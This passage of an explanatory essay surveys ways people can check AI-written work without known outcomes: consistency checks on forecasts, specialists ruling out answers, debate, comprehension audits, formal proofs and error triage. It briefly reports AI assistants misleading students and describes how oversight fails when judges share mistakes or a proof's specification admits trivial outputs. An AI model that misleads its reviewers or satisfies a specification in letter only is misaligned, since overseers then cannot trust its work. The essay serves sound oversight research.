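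The researchers could tell good checks from bad ones only because they knew the outcomes. They tested a few models from 2024, and part of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. A company that uses the checks on 20-year forecasts has to assume that the correlation also holds for those forecasts.

It may also disappear once developers train models to be consistent. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks but gives its users no information. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, it did better on the checks they had targeted but did not reliably become more accurate. In the election example, cutting both parties from 60% to 50% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances were 60% and 40%, it also makes the first party's correct forecast wrong.

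Later studies differ on how much inconsistency remains. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled simple logical relationships reliably. A check that nearly every model passes doesn't help anyone choose between them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still found contradictions between related forecasts by AI agents. It reports that comparing the reasoning behind the forecasts, as well as the numbers, improved consistency and accuracy. A reviewer could compare the reasoning too, because contradictory forecasts often rest on different assumptions, and she may be able to check one of them.

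### Specialists who can only say no

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer, but each expert may be able to rule out some possible answers. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from the answers that experts rule out.

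Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each from a different field. For every case, the researchers pick a specialist from one of the four fields at random and ask whether the correct diagnosis is in that field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the answer; otherwise, they can rule out one diagnosis. They then count how often the AI system chose a diagnosis that the specialist had ruled out.

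When the AI system is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and there is a one-in-three chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. If its answers match ruled-out diagnoses in 10% of these cases, it must be wrong in about 30% and right in 70%. With *K* options, and *q* as the share of cases in which the AI system avoids the ruled-out option, the formula is:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

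In the example, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out one option gives less information than the full answer, so the method needs more cases. If a system is right 70% of the time, estimating its accuracy this way takes nearly four times as many cases as using full answers, for the same precision. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it takes about 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues tested a model on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Ruled-out answers gave an estimated accuracy of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while full answers gave about 19%.

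No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the "no" answers from the known correct ones, so the "no" answers were never wrong. In practice, a cardiologist might fail to recognise an unusual heart condition. If specialists wrongly rule out 10% of the cases that belong to their field, an AI system that is always right would appear to be right only 90% of the time, and nobody could detect this without better diagnoses.

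The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. It could suit an engineering team looking for the source of a fault, because the engineers responsible for each component can say whether it is working. It is much harder to apply to a recommendation to close an office. When it applies, it can give a reviewer prompt feedback on a particular case. If she approved a diagnosis of heart disease and the cardiologist rules it out, she has found a false approval.

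### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The person doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out.

In experiments, human judges have done better with debate than with a single adviser. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to one adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistants that misled students had no opponent to contradict them.

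These debaters could quote from the story, and a computer confirmed that the quotations were real, so judges had some facts they could rely on. A debate about whether a future model will behave well may have no such text. Debate also depends on at least one debater seeing the flaw and being able to explain it to the judge. If both debaters run on the same model, or on models that share mistakes, both may fail to mention it.

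As of late 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in its regular work.

### Do people understand what they approved?

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people who approve AI-written research instead of the research itself. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice to limit cramming. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

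The team passes if at least one person can adequately explain each important part. Nobody has to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, because often no expert could. If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

A few audits can reveal widespread ignorance. If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

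Bodkin and colleagues also found signs that people are examining code less closely. They compared code changes in open-source AI projects from early 2024 with those from mid-2026. Regular contributors' median output had nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by 64% for changes with detectable AI involvement and by 54% for the rest. But people reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use in both periods. Reviewers may have been reading less carefully, or the code may have needed fewer comments. The projects were public, and leading AI companies may work differently.

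A comprehension audit would show a reviewer which parts of her work she can't explain, and she could act on that immediately. No company has tried one yet. But people can understand work thoroughly and still be wrong about it. The FBI's hair examiners, for example, could probably have explained their method very well. To find out whether teams that pass these audits make fewer false approvals, someone would have to test those teams on work with known errors.

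### What a proof settles

If a computer checks and accepts a formal proof, people can be almost certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They don't need to trust the proof's author, understand how it was found or wait for an outcome. For software, a proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test. The railway manager from an earlier example could test a few thousand timetables for collisions, while a proof could show that the program will never put two trains on the same track at once.

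But a proof establishes only the statement that was proved. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a proof that the result is always in ascending order. A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company also has to require that the result contain the same numbers as the original list. Likewise, the railway program could meet the condition in its proof by cancelling every train.

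In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three computer systems whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. The bugs came from mistaken specifications, faulty verification tools and assumptions about the unproved software around each system, none of which the proofs covered. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

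People can partly check a formal statement without ground truth. The statement is often far shorter than its proof, so an expert can read it closely even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. She can also try it on simple cases. If she checks which outputs the sorting condition allows for the list 3, 1, 2, she may notice that it allows an empty list. These checks wouldn't catch a misunderstanding she shares with whoever wrote the statement.

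Much of the work that lacks outcomes can't be stated formally. Nobody knows how to write "this contract protects the client" or "this model has no hidden goal" precisely enough for a computer to check.

### The methods compared

| Method | Main assumption | Can people check it without ground truth? | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reviewers' errors are independent | Only partly, because a mistake everyone makes looks like a right answer | Errors that a colleague caught and she missed |
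| Peer prediction | Colleagues report honestly and don't coordinate on a shortcut | Only partly | How well her reports match theirs |
| Consistency checks | True answers must obey the rule | Yes, by reasoning | That at least one of several answers is wrong |
| Specialists ruling out answers | The right answer is on the list, and specialists don't rule it out | No | A definite error, if the specialist is right |
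| Debate | A debater will see any important flaw and can explain it | No | Specific objections that she can look into |
| Comprehension audit | People who understand work will notice its faults | No | Which parts she can't explain |
| Formal proof | The statement says what people meant | Partly, by reading it and trying simple cases | Which step fails, if one does |

### Deciding what to check in full

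These methods can also help an institution decide where to spend its experts' time. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a system that estimates when the judges on an AI panel are likely to all miss the same false claim. When they are, the system sends the panel's approval to be checked against outside evidence instead of relying on the vote.

In an invented example, a company has approved 10,000 outputs. Several AI models agree with 9,000 of the approvals and disagree with the other 1,000. Experts fully check 100 random outputs from each group and find 20 errors in the disputed sample and one in the other. This gives the reviewers 21 errors to learn from. If the experts had instead checked 200 outputs chosen at random from all 10,000, they would have found about six.

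If the experts had checked only disputed outputs, they would have found more errors but learned nothing about the 9,000 undisputed ones. They found one error in the 100 undisputed outputs they checked, which suggests about 90 errors among the 9,000, with a 95% upper bound of about 420. The disputed group probably contains about 200. The undisputed outputs could therefore contain more errors than the disputed ones, and only checking a random sample of them can narrow the range.
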